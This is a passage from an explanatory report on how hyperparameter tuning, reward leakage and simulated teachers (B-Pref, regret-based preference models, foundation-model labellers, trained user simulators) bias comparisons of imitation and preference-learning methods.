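| 20 | 15.5% |

With 25 datasets, the figure fell to about 10 per cent. These odds assume that tasks are picked at random, and a researcher who picks them to suit a favourite method can do much better. Among the random subsets, the researchers found one with 12 datasets that put BCQ clearly first and one with 10 that favoured Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from the recording so far and a target return. Benchmarks of this size are not unusual, as the original Decision Transformer paper used 12 continuous-control datasets.

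The full set of 57 datasets isn't a perfect standard either. Nearly half of it comes from MuJoCo, and larger subsets agree with it more partly because they contain more of its datasets. A different collection of 57 might have had another winner. BCQ did best at guiding a ball through mazes and worst on Atari, and rankings also changed depending on whether people, scripts or trained agents had made the recordings. For a user with one kind of task, results on similar tasks are more useful than the overall ranking.

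### Selecting on some runs and reporting on others

The highest score in a search is usually high partly because of luck, and trying more settings increases this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method has a true average of 70 whatever its settings, but single runs vary around that with a standard deviation of 10. If a researcher runs ten settings once each and reports the best score, it will be about 85 on average. With 100 settings, it will be about 95. Two identical methods would therefore appear to differ by about 10 points if one had ten trials and the other had 100.

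Statisticians call this maximisation bias. If Ḡ_h is the average score of setting h over the runs in the search, then

E[max Ḡ_h] ≥ max E[Ḡ_h],

where both maximums are over the settings. The left side is what the researcher reports on average, and the right side is the true average score of the best setting. Averaging more runs per setting shrinks the gap without closing it. With five runs of each of the ten settings, the best average in the example would still be about 77.

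Two-stage tuning removes this bias from the reported score. The researcher first runs every setting a few times and selects the one with the best average, then runs that setting again with new seeds, usually many more than in the first stage, and reports only the new runs. In the example, the new runs would average 70. The same reasoning suggests using new teachers in the second stage of a study with people, because settings chosen using feedback from ten people may suit those ten better than others.

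Patterson and colleagues recommend two-stage tuning as a reasonable start, but note that it discards the first-stage runs and ignores uncertainty about the selection. If the first stage picks a mediocre setting by chance, 100 new runs will give a precise estimate of a mediocre score, which understates what the method can do. Repeating the whole search would show how much the result depends on the selection, but 100 repeats of a search over 50 settings with 10 runs per setting would take 50,000 runs.

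To save computation, they also propose reusing the original 500 runs. For each setting, a program draws ten times at random from its ten runs, allowing repeats, and averages the results. It records the best average across the settings, then repeats the whole process many times. The spread of these best averages shows how unstable the selection is. Their mean is still too high, because the same runs are used to select each winning setting and to score it, so a trustworthy score still requires new runs.

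The JumpStart researchers averaged the best quarter of trials for each algorithm and dataset, rather than relying on the single best trial, and compared the results with runs using new seeds. The scores were nearly identical, and the two sets of rankings had a τ of 0.94 for the interquartile mean and 0.83 for the optimality gap.

Choosing which seeds to report is much worse. When Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce the published SAC results, they came closest by keeping only the best 5 of 30 runs. This doesn't prove that the original researchers did the same, since five unselected runs can also score well by chance.

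### Automated search and fresh seeds

*Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) compared programs that search for settings automatically with settings that other researchers had chosen by hand. One program, DEHB, starts many settings on short training runs, continues only the promising ones, and combines good settings to make new ones. On three video games, where the hand-tuned settings came from a search of 810 runs, DEHB had a slightly better average rank with a budget of 16 runs (1.7 against 2.0) and with 64 (1.0 against 1.3). Three games are too few to show that DEHB would usually win, but they do show that good tuning doesn't always take hundreds of runs. This makes it practical for a study to tune its baselines as well as its new method.

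An automated search can also exploit luck more thoroughly than a person would. On Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-part arm and lower scores are better, Eimer and colleagues used DEHB and random search to select settings by their average score over three seeds, then tested those settings on new seeds.

| | Score on the tuning seeds | Score on new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| DEHB | 76 | 381 |
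| Random search | 88 | 99 |

DEHB looked better on the tuning seeds but did far worse on the new ones. On Pendulum, another swing-up task, it stayed ahead on new seeds, with 145 against 159. Tuning on more seeds did not reliably solve the problem. On Acrobot, DEHB's score on new seeds was worse with five tuning seeds than with three.

Eimer and colleagues recommend giving every method in a comparison, including the baselines, the same tuning budget, and reporting results only on seeds that were not used for tuning. If a paper reports results for its own method on the tuning seeds and for a baseline on new seeds, the baseline can lose by a wide margin even if the two are equally good.

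### Sensitivity as a cost

A method is sensitive if small changes to its settings change its score a lot. Researchers can show this by plotting the score against each value of a hyperparameter. A flat curve means almost any value will do, while a narrow peak means the method will be hard to tune on a new task. If the best score is at the edge of the plot, researchers should extend the range of values they test. Patterson and colleagues warn that a curve with too few points can make a method look more sensitive than it is. Showing that a method is insensitive takes even more work, because researchers have to test many values over a wide range, perhaps on several tasks.

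Omi and colleagues measured sensitivity as the correlation between each hyperparameter's value and the score. Most algorithms depended mainly on one to three hyperparameters, but which ones mattered varied by task. On Atari, the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm. In continuous control, the discount factor mattered most for BCQ, and network size for Decision Transformer. A study that tunes only the learning rate would therefore favor ACT, which depends mainly on the learning rate, over BCQ. Correlation can miss a hyperparameter whose best value lies in the middle of its range, because the score's rise and fall cancel out.

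Sensitivity matters more when each trial takes a teacher's time. Behavioural cloning can reuse the same recordings, so extra tuning takes only computing time. With TAMER, people respond to what the agent does, and an agent with different settings will do different things, so a proper trial of new settings needs a new teaching session. If methods A and B in the earlier example both worked this way and a session took 15 minutes, A would need nine sessions, or two and a quarter hours, before its expected score passed B's. B would need only one session. A comparison at equal human effort should include the teaching time used for tuning.

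How much sensitivity to tuning should count depends on who will use the result. A researcher who wants to know the most a method can achieve may reasonably tune it as far as possible and treat tuning as a separate problem. So may someone whose agent will only ever work in a simulator that takes few resources to run. Patterson and colleagues describe the opposite case, an algorithm that controls the cooling of a data centre, where trying even a handful of settings on the real system may be unrealistic. An operator there gets only one attempt, so the relevant scores in the example are 45 for A and 70 for B.

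## How can settings be chosen when the true reward is not available?

The studies in the previous section mostly tuned each method by its score on the test task, which researchers calculate from the ground-truth reward. But people teach agents mainly for tasks where nobody has written down a reward. A family teaching a robot to tidy the kitchen can't try 200 settings and keep the one with the highest return, because it can't calculate the return. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) call it a major flaw that researchers still use the true reward to choose settings for imitation learning, since an agent could learn from that reward directly if it were available.

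Some recent papers still use the true reward to choose settings. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) used a search program to find the settings with the highest reward, scoring each setting by the best of ten tests during training. *SynIL* (2026), which presents a method for learning from flawed demonstrations, adjusted one hyperparameter by hand to get the highest correlation with the true reward.

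### How the reward leaks into a method

One of the algorithms that Hussenot and colleagues tested, adversarial imitation learning, shows how a setting can carry information about the task. It trains a classifier to estimate the probability D that a step came from the demonstrator, and it rewards the agent for steps with a high D. The search by Hussenot and colleagues included two versions of this reward, log D and −log(1 − D). The first is always negative, so an agent may do best by ending the episode early, as in the Cart Pole example with a negative constant. The second is always positive, which encourages long episodes. In a walking task where a fall ends the episode, long episodes are good. A researcher who tries both versions and keeps the one with the higher return has used the true reward to tell the agent to stay upright. (Another option in the search, which extends the reward past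 the end of an episode, can reduce this effect.)

A method with more settings of this kind has more ways to benefit from the true reward. In the earlier invented example, method A scored 90 with a tenth of its settings and 40 with the rest, while method B always scored 70. If someone tries 20 settings of A and uses the true reward to pick the best, A beats B by about 14 points on average. Without the true reward, someone who picks a setting for A at random scores 45 on average and would do better with B. A beats B on average only if another way of choosing finds a good setting more than 60 per cent of the time.

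### Comparing the agent with the demonstrator

Hussenot and colleagues tested ways to choose settings without the true reward. They used nine simulated tasks, five in which a robot walks or runs and four in which a robot hand does things like opening a door. They trained agents with behavioural cloning, adversarial imitation and PWIL, which rewards the agent for staying close to the demonstrated states and actions. For each algorithm and task, they tried 100 random settings with five seeds per setting, for a total of 13,500 agents. To mimic researchers who can try fewer settings, they repeatedly drew 25 of the 100, chose one without looking at the reward, and then checked its true return.

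Researchers have tried several substitutes for the true reward. Action error is the average squared difference between the agent's actions and the demonstrator's in the recorded states. State divergence uses the Wasserstein distance to compare the states the agent visits with those in the demonstrations. This distance is roughly how far the points in one set would have to move, on average, to match the other set. A third measure detects unfamiliar states, and a fourth is the agent's total reward under the reward function that the imitation algorithm produces.

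State divergence worked best for all three algorithms. Using it to choose both the algorithm and the settings produced agents that performed about as well as the demonstrator. But on the hand tasks, each algorithm did much worse with settings chosen by any of the substitutes than with those chosen by the true return. Published scores for such tasks may therefore greatly overstate what a user without a reward would get.

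Action error was less reliable. When used to choose an algorithm, it favoured behavioural cloning even where another algorithm was better, probably because behavioural cloning is trained to minimise this error.

Using state divergence requires a sensible way to measure the distance between two states, which is hard with camera images, and it requires running the agent, which takes time on a real robot. It also makes sense only if the demonstrator is worth copying. In Enduro, agents taught by preferences far outscored the demonstrator, so selecting by state divergence could have rejected the best agents. Demonstrations given to a preference method just for tuning would also count as extra human effort.

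### Predicting held-out actions and preferences

An approach that takes fewer resources is to set some of the data aside and test how well the agent predicts it. In *RACE*, Kim, Nah and Lee (2026) tested this on the narrower problem of choosing between 12 checkpoints (versions of an agent saved during one training run). On eight simulated tasks for two-armed robots, action error on held-out demonstrations had an average rank correlation with success rate of −0.22 (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse), although the uncertainty range included zero. The average was 0.52 for the loss that the algorithm minimises in training.

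One of their experiments shows why average error can mislead. They added noise to the actions of an agent that puts a lid on a box, either a little throughout the task or a lot while the robot was lining up the lid. Action error changed by about 2.5 per cent in both cases, but the success rate fell by 4 percentage points in the first case and 40 in the second.

Kim and colleagues' own measure, RACE, tolerates differences no larger than those between demonstrations in similar situations. After a large error, it gives later steps less weight, since the agent would probably no longer be where the recording is. Its rank correlation with success was 0.83. However, RACE also has settings to choose. Across several sources of test data, the correlation was 0.80 when they adjusted the settings for each task and 0.69 when all tasks shared one set. Choosing the best settings for a new task seems to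 require the success rates that RACE is meant to replace.

Choosing settings by how well the reward function predicts held-out preferences has a similar weakness. According to *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2024), the reward function that predicts preferences most accurately often produces a poor agent. One possible reason is that accuracy depends only on which clip gets the higher total reward, while the agent's behaviour also depends on how much higher it is. As an invented example, suppose one reward function gives three clips totals of 1, 2.5 and 3, and another gives them 1, 2.5 and 100. Both predict the same preferences, but if the agent can choose between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the other two, the certain outcome has the higher expected reward under the first function (2.5 against 2),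 and the gamble does under the second (50.5 against 2.5).

Hong and colleagues propose a training loss that adapts to how clear each preference is. They report that with this loss, choosing settings by the reward function's accuracy gives reasonably good agents. Without it, they say, researchers usually have to tune the reward function and the agent's training together and judge both by the agent's performance.

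Christiano and colleagues used held-out preferences only to limit overfitting in their reward models. They set aside about 37 per cent of the data for each model and adjusted a penalty on large network weights to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. This doesn't require the true reward, but it can't determine how fast the agent should learn. For the agent itself, they kept settings known to work in ordinary reinforcement learning and adjusted only the exploration bonus in the robot tasks.

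### Borrowing settings from other tasks

Settings can also come from a similar task that does have a reward. Hussenot and colleagues published a score for every pair of tasks, one used to choose the settings and the other to test them. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 1 matches the demonstrator. Averaging their figures gives:

| | Settings chosen on the test task | Settings chosen on one other task |
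|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| PWIL | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Adversarial imitation | 1.05 | 0.56 |

The order reverses when researchers have to borrow settings from other tasks instead of using the test task's reward, and adversarial imitation goes from first to last. For example, its best settings for a one-legged hopping robot scored 1.19 on that task but 0.08 on opening a door. The scores in the first column are probably a little too high, because the researchers seem to have used the same runs to choose settings and to score them. The order in the second column also depends on the tasks. Among the walking and running tasks alone, PWIL does best with borrowed settings, at 0.79. Hussenot and colleagues found that borrowing worked better with more source tasks, but never as well as choosing by state divergence on the test task.

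Omi and colleagues used the JumpStart runs to produce one set of default hyperparameters for each algorithm. They kept the best 10 per cent of trials from each source task, pooled them across tasks, and took the median of each numerical hyperparameter and the most common value of each categorical one. They reasoned that good values cover broad, overlapping ranges, so a value near the middle should suit many tasks.

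The new defaults were tested on 25 tasks that weren't used to choose them, with six algorithms that learn from recordings. The interquartile mean score was 0.47 with the existing defaults of a popular software library, 0.70 with the new defaults and 0.93 with full tuning on each task. The new defaults therefore achieved half the benefit of full tuning without any trials on the new task.

Defaults of this kind still require a reward on the source tasks, where someone must first do a great many training runs. Taking each median separately also ignores combinations, such as a high learning rate that works only with a large network. An algorithm that nobody has tuned widely has no such defaults, so a comparison may favour older methods unless researchers derive defaults for all methods from the same source tasks.

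Copying settings from an earlier paper is simpler. *PB²* (2025), which introduces a preference method, uses the same settings for its reward model and learning algorithm as earlier work so that the methods can be compared directly. This prevents extra tuning of those settings from deciding the result, but the copied settings may suit the older method better.

### Tuning that takes people's time

People can also watch the candidates and choose the best. This works for any teaching method, but it takes a lot of time when candidates perform similarly. To measure success on real robots, Kim and colleagues ran 30 attempts with each of 10 checkpoints on three tasks, or 900 attempts for each type of agent. If each attempt took one minute (an invented figure), a person would spend 15 hours watching. In that time, they could give 11,250 preferences at the rate assumed in the Atari study. A measure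 like RACE could reduce the viewing time by producing a shortlist. Hussenot and colleagues also warn that biased judges will select biased agents.

For some methods, even producing the candidates takes human time. As with TAMER, a preference method that asks about the agent's current behaviour needs new feedback for each setting. Suppose each setting needs 1,000 preferences. At 750 an hour,

20 × 1,000 / 750 ≈ 27 hours,

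while the one run that appears in the paper accounts for only 1.3 of them. A demonstration method with 1.3 hours of recordings could reuse them for all 20 settings.

Researchers can reuse some of the preferences they have already collected, for example to choose the size of the reward model's network. They can't reliably do this for settings that change how the agent practises, because the agent may reach situations that no recorded clip shows. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting preferences during training stops the agent from exploiting errors in the learned reward function, which reused preferences can't do. The same problem affects demonstrations in the DAgger algorithm, which needs the teacher's actions in states the agent has just reached.

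The time it takes to collect human feedback affects how much evidence studies gather. On one set of robot tasks, *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) reports five seeds per method with simulated feedback but, because of that time, only two with people. Its agents needed at most 100 answers from people on the tasks with published budgets for human feedback. At 100 answers per setting, collecting feedback for 20 settings would take under three hours, so tuning with people is sometimes practical.

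### Tuning on simulated teachers and freezing the settings

To save people's time, researchers usually tune with a simulated teacher, freeze the settings, and then have people do the teaching. If they tune on the test task, the true reward leaks into the settings through both the simulated teacher's answers and the scores used to choose the settings. Tuning on other tasks avoids this, but the settings may still suit the simulated teacher better than they suit people.

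Reaction delay is the simplest case. Knox and Stone set TAMER's credit window to allow for the time people take to press a key. Tuning with a simulated teacher that responds instantly would select a window with no delay. If researchers then kept that setting for human teachers, each key press would reward or punish the wrong steps.

The assumed rate of human error is another such setting. Suppose a learned reward function scores clip A 8 points higher than clip B, and a person picks B by mistake. Under the plain Bradley-Terry model, the training penalty for that comparison is about 8. If the model assumes that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, as Christiano and colleagues did, the penalty is about 3. Tuning on a simulated teacher that never makes mistakes would give no reason to keep this assumption, and without it each human mistake would distort the reward function more.

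The kind of error matters as well as the rate. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) tested an algorithm that learns directly from comparisons, with 25 per cent of the simulated answers reversed. Learning collapsed when the errors were spread evenly, but they had little effect when they fell mostly on pairs that were nearly equal. A researcher who tuned on evenly spread errors might choose settings that are far too cautious for people who err only on close calls. Tuning on close-call errors when people's errors are evenly spread could be worse.

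How often to collect feedback depends on people's time. In *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark that uses simulated teachers, one algorithm collects preferences every 5,000 steps on robot-arm tasks and every 20,000 on a walking task. Frequent short sessions are no problem for a program, which can answer at any moment, but a person may have to wait between them. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists separate settings for its experiments with people, which have a session every 20,000 steps and 8 or 10 questions per session.

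Freezing settings favours the method with fewer settings that depend on how people behave. In a comparison of TAMER with preferences, for example, tuning on a simulated teacher with no delay would lead to a poor credit window for TAMER but hardly affect preferences, since people answer after the clips have ended. A simulated teacher that makes no errors could harm preferences more than TAMER. Researchers can reduce the problem by freezing only the settings that don't depend on people, such as network size, and choosing the others from a short pilot with separate teachers. Timing a few dozen key presses gives a reaction delay, and showing some pairs of clips twice shows roughly how consistent people are. Both take minutes, whereas a full search would take days. Each method should get the same amount of pilot time.

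## What do simulated teachers represent, and what do they leave out?

Some studies use simulated teachers only for tuning, but many use them for the whole experiment. One reason is that they save human time. In the main experiment by Metz and colleagues, software produced five separate sets of 10,000 comparisons for each of ten tasks. People making 750 comparisons an hour would have needed about 667 hours to produce them, and comparisons were only one of the six kinds of feedback. Researchers can also control simulated users, which makes experiments reproducible, according to *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), an overview of programs that stand in for users. A laboratory testing a new method next year can use exactly the same simulated teacher, which would be impossible with people.

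### Labellers, demonstrators and advisers

The simplest simulated teacher is a perfect labeller, which adds up the ground-truth reward in each of two clips and picks the one with the higher total. A scripted demonstrator is a program that can already do the task, such as a hand-written controller or an agent trained on the ground-truth reward. Its runs serve as demonstrations.

A simulated adviser can need as few as two settings. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which tested advice on Mountain Car, used accuracy, the probability that a piece of advice is optimal, and availability, the probability that the adviser gives advice when it has the chance. For example, with an accuracy of 0.9 and an availability of 0.5, an adviser with 200 opportunities gives about 100 pieces of advice, about 10 of them wrong. *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive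 Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments* (2021) used an "optimistic" adviser that gave correct advice at every step and a "realistic" one with settings taken from a trial with people.

Even with realistic settings, a simulated teacher's errors may be unrealistic. The program makes its 10 mistakes at random, so in a state that comes up often, correct advice outnumbers wrong advice. But a beginner who thinks the car should never reverse gives the same wrong advice in the same states every time. This does more damage if the advice takes the form of a rule; *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which reports a trial with human advisers, warns that incorrect advice becomes a major problem when it is general.

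### The six teachers in B-Pref

The benchmark *B-Pref* (2021) makes the perfect labeller less perfect in several ways. Given clips A and B, its program works through four steps:

1. If the ground-truth totals of both clips are below a skip threshold, it discards the question.
2. If the totals differ by less than a tie threshold, it calls the clips equally good.
3. Otherwise, it chooses a clip at random, using the probability below.
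4. It reverses that choice with probability ε, to imitate a slip.

The probability in the third step is the Bradley-Terry model with two additions, β and γ:

P(teacher prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(S(B) − S(A)))),

where S = Σ γᴴ⁻ᵗ rₜ, summing from t = 1 to H.

Here rₜ is the ground-truth reward at step t of a clip with H steps. The rationality parameter β controls how reliably the teacher picks the better clip. With β = 1 and γ = 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model, and a teacher comparing clips with total rewards of 3 and 1 picks the better one with probability 0.88. Lowering β to 0.25 reduces that probability to 1 / (1 + e⁻⁰·⁵), or about 0.62. At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches the perfect labeller.

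The discount γ models a teacher's short memory by giving earlier steps less weight. With γ = 0.9 and a clip of 50 steps, the last ten steps carry about 65 per cent of the weight. This can change which clip the teacher prefers. Suppose clip A has rewards of 3, 0 and 0, and clip B has rewards of 0, 0 and 2.5. Clip A has the higher total, but the discounted sums are 2.43 for A and 2.5 for B, so a forgetful teacher prefers B.

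The benchmark has six teachers, five of which differ from the perfect one in a single respect:

| Teacher | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the higher total |
| Stoc | Chooses at random with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Reverses 10% of its choices |
| Skip | Discards questions about two poor clips |
| Equal | Calls close pairs a tie |
| Myopic | Discounts earlier steps with γ = 0.9 |

For Skip and Equal, the threshold is a tenth of the current agent's average reward over the length of a clip. If the agent earns 400 in an episode of 1,000 steps, it averages 20 per 50-step clip, so the threshold is 2. Once the agent earns 800, the threshold is 4, and the Skip teacher discards some pairs it would have judged before.

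The Stoc teacher has no such adjustment, so its reliability depends on the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the totals of 3 and 1 become 30 and 10, and the probability of choosing the better clip rises from 0.88 to almost exactly 1, even though the clips and the best policy are the same. A teacher with β = 1 can therefore make frequent mistakes on one task and almost none on another.

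The researchers used these teachers to compare two preference algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. PEBBLE reuses the agent's old experience whenever the reward function changes, and PrefPPO is an updated version of the method by Christiano and colleagues. PEBBLE did better in most of the tests, but both often did badly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers. On one walking task, agents learned more from the Skip and Equal teachers than from the Oracle, so a teacher that always picks the better clip isn't necessarily the best one. On the other walking task, training on softened labels, which allow for some human error, improved results only marginally with the Mistake teacher.

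Changing one flaw at a time in a simulated teacher shows the effect of each. But a person may forget, make mistakes and skip questions in the same session, and the results don't show how an algorithm would perform when these flaws are combined.

### Six kinds of feedback from one reward function

Metz and colleagues extended simulation beyond preferences. For each task, they trained several expert agents on the ground-truth reward, kept the best four, and cut clips of up to 50 steps from versions of these agents saved at 20 points during training. The clips therefore ranged from clumsy to skilled. Software then turned them into feedback:

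- For ratings, it divided the range of discounted returns into ten equal bins and gave each clip a score from 1 to 10.
- For comparisons, it preferred the clip with the higher return and left out pairs that were nearly equal.
- For corrections, it restarted the task where a clip began, let the experts take over, and paired the original with the best expert attempt if that attempt was better.
- For demonstrations, it used the same expert attempts without the originals. The learning algorithm treated each one as better than a clip of random behaviour.
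- For descriptions, it sorted all the states and actions into 10,000 groups of similar ones and gave each group its average reward.
- For descriptive preferences, it compared the average rewards of two groups.

The experts varied in skill. On a two-legged walking task, the four that the researchers kept had average returns from 3,717 to 5,860. The skill of these agents limits the quality of their demonstrations and corrections, whereas ratings and comparisons come directly from the reward function and are as accurate as their format allows before noise is added. Metz and colleagues consider this mismatch the biggest limitation of their method.

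They also tested how well each kind of feedback withstands errors, using a single noise level, b, for all six. For ratings, they added random noise with a standard deviation of b times the ten-point scale. For descriptions, the standard deviation was b times the range of the groups' rewards. For comparisons, they added noise to the clips' returns and preferred the clip with the higher noisy return. For demonstrations, they shifted the recorded states and actions by b times their usual variation. They cut off the noise at the ends of each range.

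The same b corrupts some kinds of feedback more than others. If b = 0.25, each clip gets its own noise and the cut-offs are ignored, noise reverses the order of two clips 39 per cent of the time when their returns differ by 10 per cent of the range, and 8 per cent of the time when they differ by half the range. The same b slightly blurs the numbers in a demonstration, but the algorithm always labels the demonstration as better than random behaviour. This may be why noise affected the reward functions learned from demonstrations less than those learned from ratings or comparisons.

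The noise in demonstrations is also too mild because earlier mistakes don't affect later moves. When a person makes a wrong move, the rest of the demonstration starts from a worse position, but the software only altered the finished recording, which the researchers acknowledge is simplistic. They add that their noise for comparisons may underestimate human error because it rarely reverses a clear choice the way a misplaced click would. It would be fairer to base the noise for each kind of feedback on the errors people make when giving it, and the researchers encourage studies that do this.

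Descriptions were the most robust to noise. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agents, particularly those that learned from corrections. Metz and colleagues suspect that the noise stopped the reward function from fitting tiny differences between similar clips.

### Do people add up rewards or judge decisions?

The perfect labeller and all the teachers in *B-Pref* judge a clip by the rewards inside it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how good the agent's decisions were. They measure this by regret, which is how much worse off the agent is than if it had acted perfectly throughout the clip. When actions have predictable results,

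regret = best return from the start − (reward in the clip + best return from the end).

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for every step and is five steps from its destination. In clip A, it drives two steps the wrong way. In clip B, it drives two steps towards the destination but hits a roadblock, which costs an extra point. Another route of the same length would have avoided the roadblock.

| | Reward in the clip | Best return from the end | Regret |
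|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | −2 | −7 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |
| Clip B | −3 | −3 | −5 − (−3 − 3) = 1 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a teacher that adds up rewards prefers clip A with a probability of 0.73. If the teacher uses regret in the same formula, where lower is better, it prefers clip B with a probability of 0.95. Most people would probably choose B too, since the van in clip A is going the wrong way.

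Knox and colleagues tested which account fits people better on a delivery task of this sort. They taught 50 people the rewards as amounts of money, then collected 1,812 preferences from them. They scored each model's predictions with the penalty that preference learning uses, where lower is better. The average was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 57, 54 and 50 per cent for the answers people actually gave. Regret is the better model, but it leaves most of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

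With about 180 preferences or more, the regret and summed-reward models both led to near-optimal agents every time, but with about 90 or fewer, the regret model did so more often. Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited preferences based on regret are enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Preferences based on summed reward don't guarantee this, partly because they can't reveal a constant added to the reward at every step.

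Regret requires a teacher who can recognise the best action, which a beginner may not be able to do. Using regret instead of summed reward also doesn't always change the labels. Metz and colleagues judged clips by a similar measure, based on the reward an expert agent would expect, and it nearly coincided with summed reward on the simulated walking and running tasks.

People's judgements may also depend on what they think the agent can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the short road gains 10 points and a fall loses 100. The short road is better only if the car falls less than one time in ten. Regret is calculated as if the car will drive perfectly from then on, so it favours the short road,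 but a teacher who expects the car to make mistakes has good reason to prefer the long one. In an experiment with people, Dandekar and colleagues changed what participants believed about an agent's abilities, and the participants' preferences changed significantly. In simulations, the best agents usually came from teachers with realistic beliefs about what the agent could do after training.

### What these teachers lack

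None of these programs models the time that feedback takes, so a demonstration arrives as quickly as a comparison. They also leave out fatigue. The Mistake teacher reverses 10 per cent of its choices throughout, whereas a person's error rate might have the same average but rise gradually from zero to 20 per cent. In preference learning, the later questions are often about a more skilled agent whose clips are hard to tell apart, so the person would make the most mistakes just when learning depends on the finest distinctions. Leaving out fatigue therefore makes methods that need long sessions look better than they would with human teachers.

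People can also misunderstand what the researchers want. A participant who thinks that pressing no key means "fine" will make the same mistake all session, and adding random errors to a simulated teacher doesn't reproduce that. Laboratories often remove such people from their data. Knox and colleagues excluded participants who scored poorly on a test about the delivery task, so even their human preference data reflect less misunderstanding than ordinary users might show.

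A human teacher's standards may rise as the agent improves. The moving thresholds in *B-Pref* capture a little of this, but they affect only which pairs the teacher skips or calls equal. The ratings in the study by Metz and colleagues have fixed bins, so a clip that earns an 8 at the start of training would earn an 8 at the end. Whoever programs the simulated teacher could decide a comparison between TAMER and COACH, perhaps without realising it, because a fixed standard suits TAMER and a rising one suits COACH.

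A human teacher can also adapt to the learner by focusing on its current mistakes, trying a different example or stopping when the learner is good enough. Metz and colleagues generated all the feedback for their main experiment from clips of other agents before the learning agents started training, so it could not adapt to them. This removes one of the main advantages of evaluative feedback.

Finally, people have goals that a ground-truth reward can omit. Someone teaching a robot to walk may want it to move quietly or keep away from the cat, but a reward for speed accounts for neither.

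### When one reward both teaches and scores

In most of these experiments, the ground-truth reward produces the feedback and also scores the agent. Researchers may also use it to choose hyperparameters. Such experiments measure how well an algorithm can recover a known reward function from limited information about it. This is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether people could use the method to get what they want.

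The circularity is easiest to see when the reward is flawed. Suppose the ground-truth reward for a soccer task increases with every touch of the ball. A simulated teacher prefers clips with many touches, so its agent learns to tap the ball all match and earns a very high reward. People prefer clips in which the agent shoots at the goal, so their agent plays better soccer but earns a lower reward. A study that compares the agents by this reward would conclude that people are worse teachers than the program.

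The circularity also helps some methods more than others. A comparison reduces two clips to one choice, and a rating reduces 50 steps to a number from 1 to 10. A description gives the algorithm the average ground-truth reward for a group of similar states and actions, so 10,000 descriptions nearly copy the function that will score the agent. This may explain much of why descriptions performed well in the study by Metz and colleagues, who note that collecting them from people would be difficult. A person would have to estimate the average reward accurately for each of 10,000 groups.

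Researchers can make the evaluation less circular by scoring agents on something other than the reward that determines the teacher's answers. On its robot-arm tasks, *B-Pref* bases those answers on a detailed reward for every step, but scores the agent on how often it completes the task. Researchers can also teach people the reward and let them give the feedback, as Knox and colleagues did. The score then measures something the teachers were trying to achieve, although it still excludes any goals of their own.

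### Foundation models as teachers

A foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, can judge clips from a text description of the task, so researchers don't need a reward function to produce the labels. *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o this way. A language model received each clip as lists of numbers for the robot's states and actions, while a vision-language model received selected frames. Each model judged the same pair of clips several times, with the clips in varying order, and its majority answer became its label. The label's confidence score was usually the average of the model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that agreed. If four out of five answers agreed and the average stated confidence was 0.9, the score would be (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85.

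Weighted rules then combined the two labels. When the labels conflicted, the rules gave more weight to the vision-language model if the clips looked very different, and to the language model if one clip's movements were much more erratic. If neither model was confident, the program gave no preference.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents taught this way outperformed those taught by earlier foundation-model teachers. They came close to agents taught by a perfect labeller and beat them on two tasks. But the new system also used a language model to generate example behaviour before training and to make altered copies of preferred clips. The perfect labeller's agents had neither, so the results don't show that the new system's labels were better.

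Wang and colleagues measured the accuracy of the labels by comparing them with the perfect labeller's answers rather than with people's. In the soccer example, a foundation model that preferred shots at goal would be marked as inaccurate, even if every spectator agreed with it. Asking the model the same question repeatedly and taking a vote reduces random variation in its answers, but doesn't correct a misunderstanding that affects all of them.

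Each label from a foundation-model teacher also costs money, which belongs in any comparison of costs. Using the smaller GPT-4o mini cut the cost by 94 per cent but also lowered performance by 16 to 26 per cent.

### Simulated users trained on real conversations

Another approach is to train the teacher on records of real people. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained language models to play the user in conversations with an AI assistant, using about 130,000 English conversations between people and ChatGPT. Before each reply, the simulated user writes a private evaluation of the assistant's last answer, including a rating from 1 to 5. The real users hadn't written these evaluations, so the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro to infer them from the conversations.

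This approach captures users' habits without anyone having to program them. Real users criticised the assistant in about 14 per cent of turns and praised it in about 1 per cent, according to Gemini's labels. They often showed dissatisfaction only by rephrasing their request.

Naous and colleagues measured likeness to people in several ways. They tested whether the simulated user criticised the assistant at the same points as the real user, how closely its writing matched human writing on ten statistics, and how well it predicted the words people wrote. These are the results for their medium-sized model, with and without training:

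| | Instructed to act like a user | Trained on conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism at the same points (0–100) | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| Match with human writing (1 is best) | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Correlation with human ratings | 0.30 | 0.40 |

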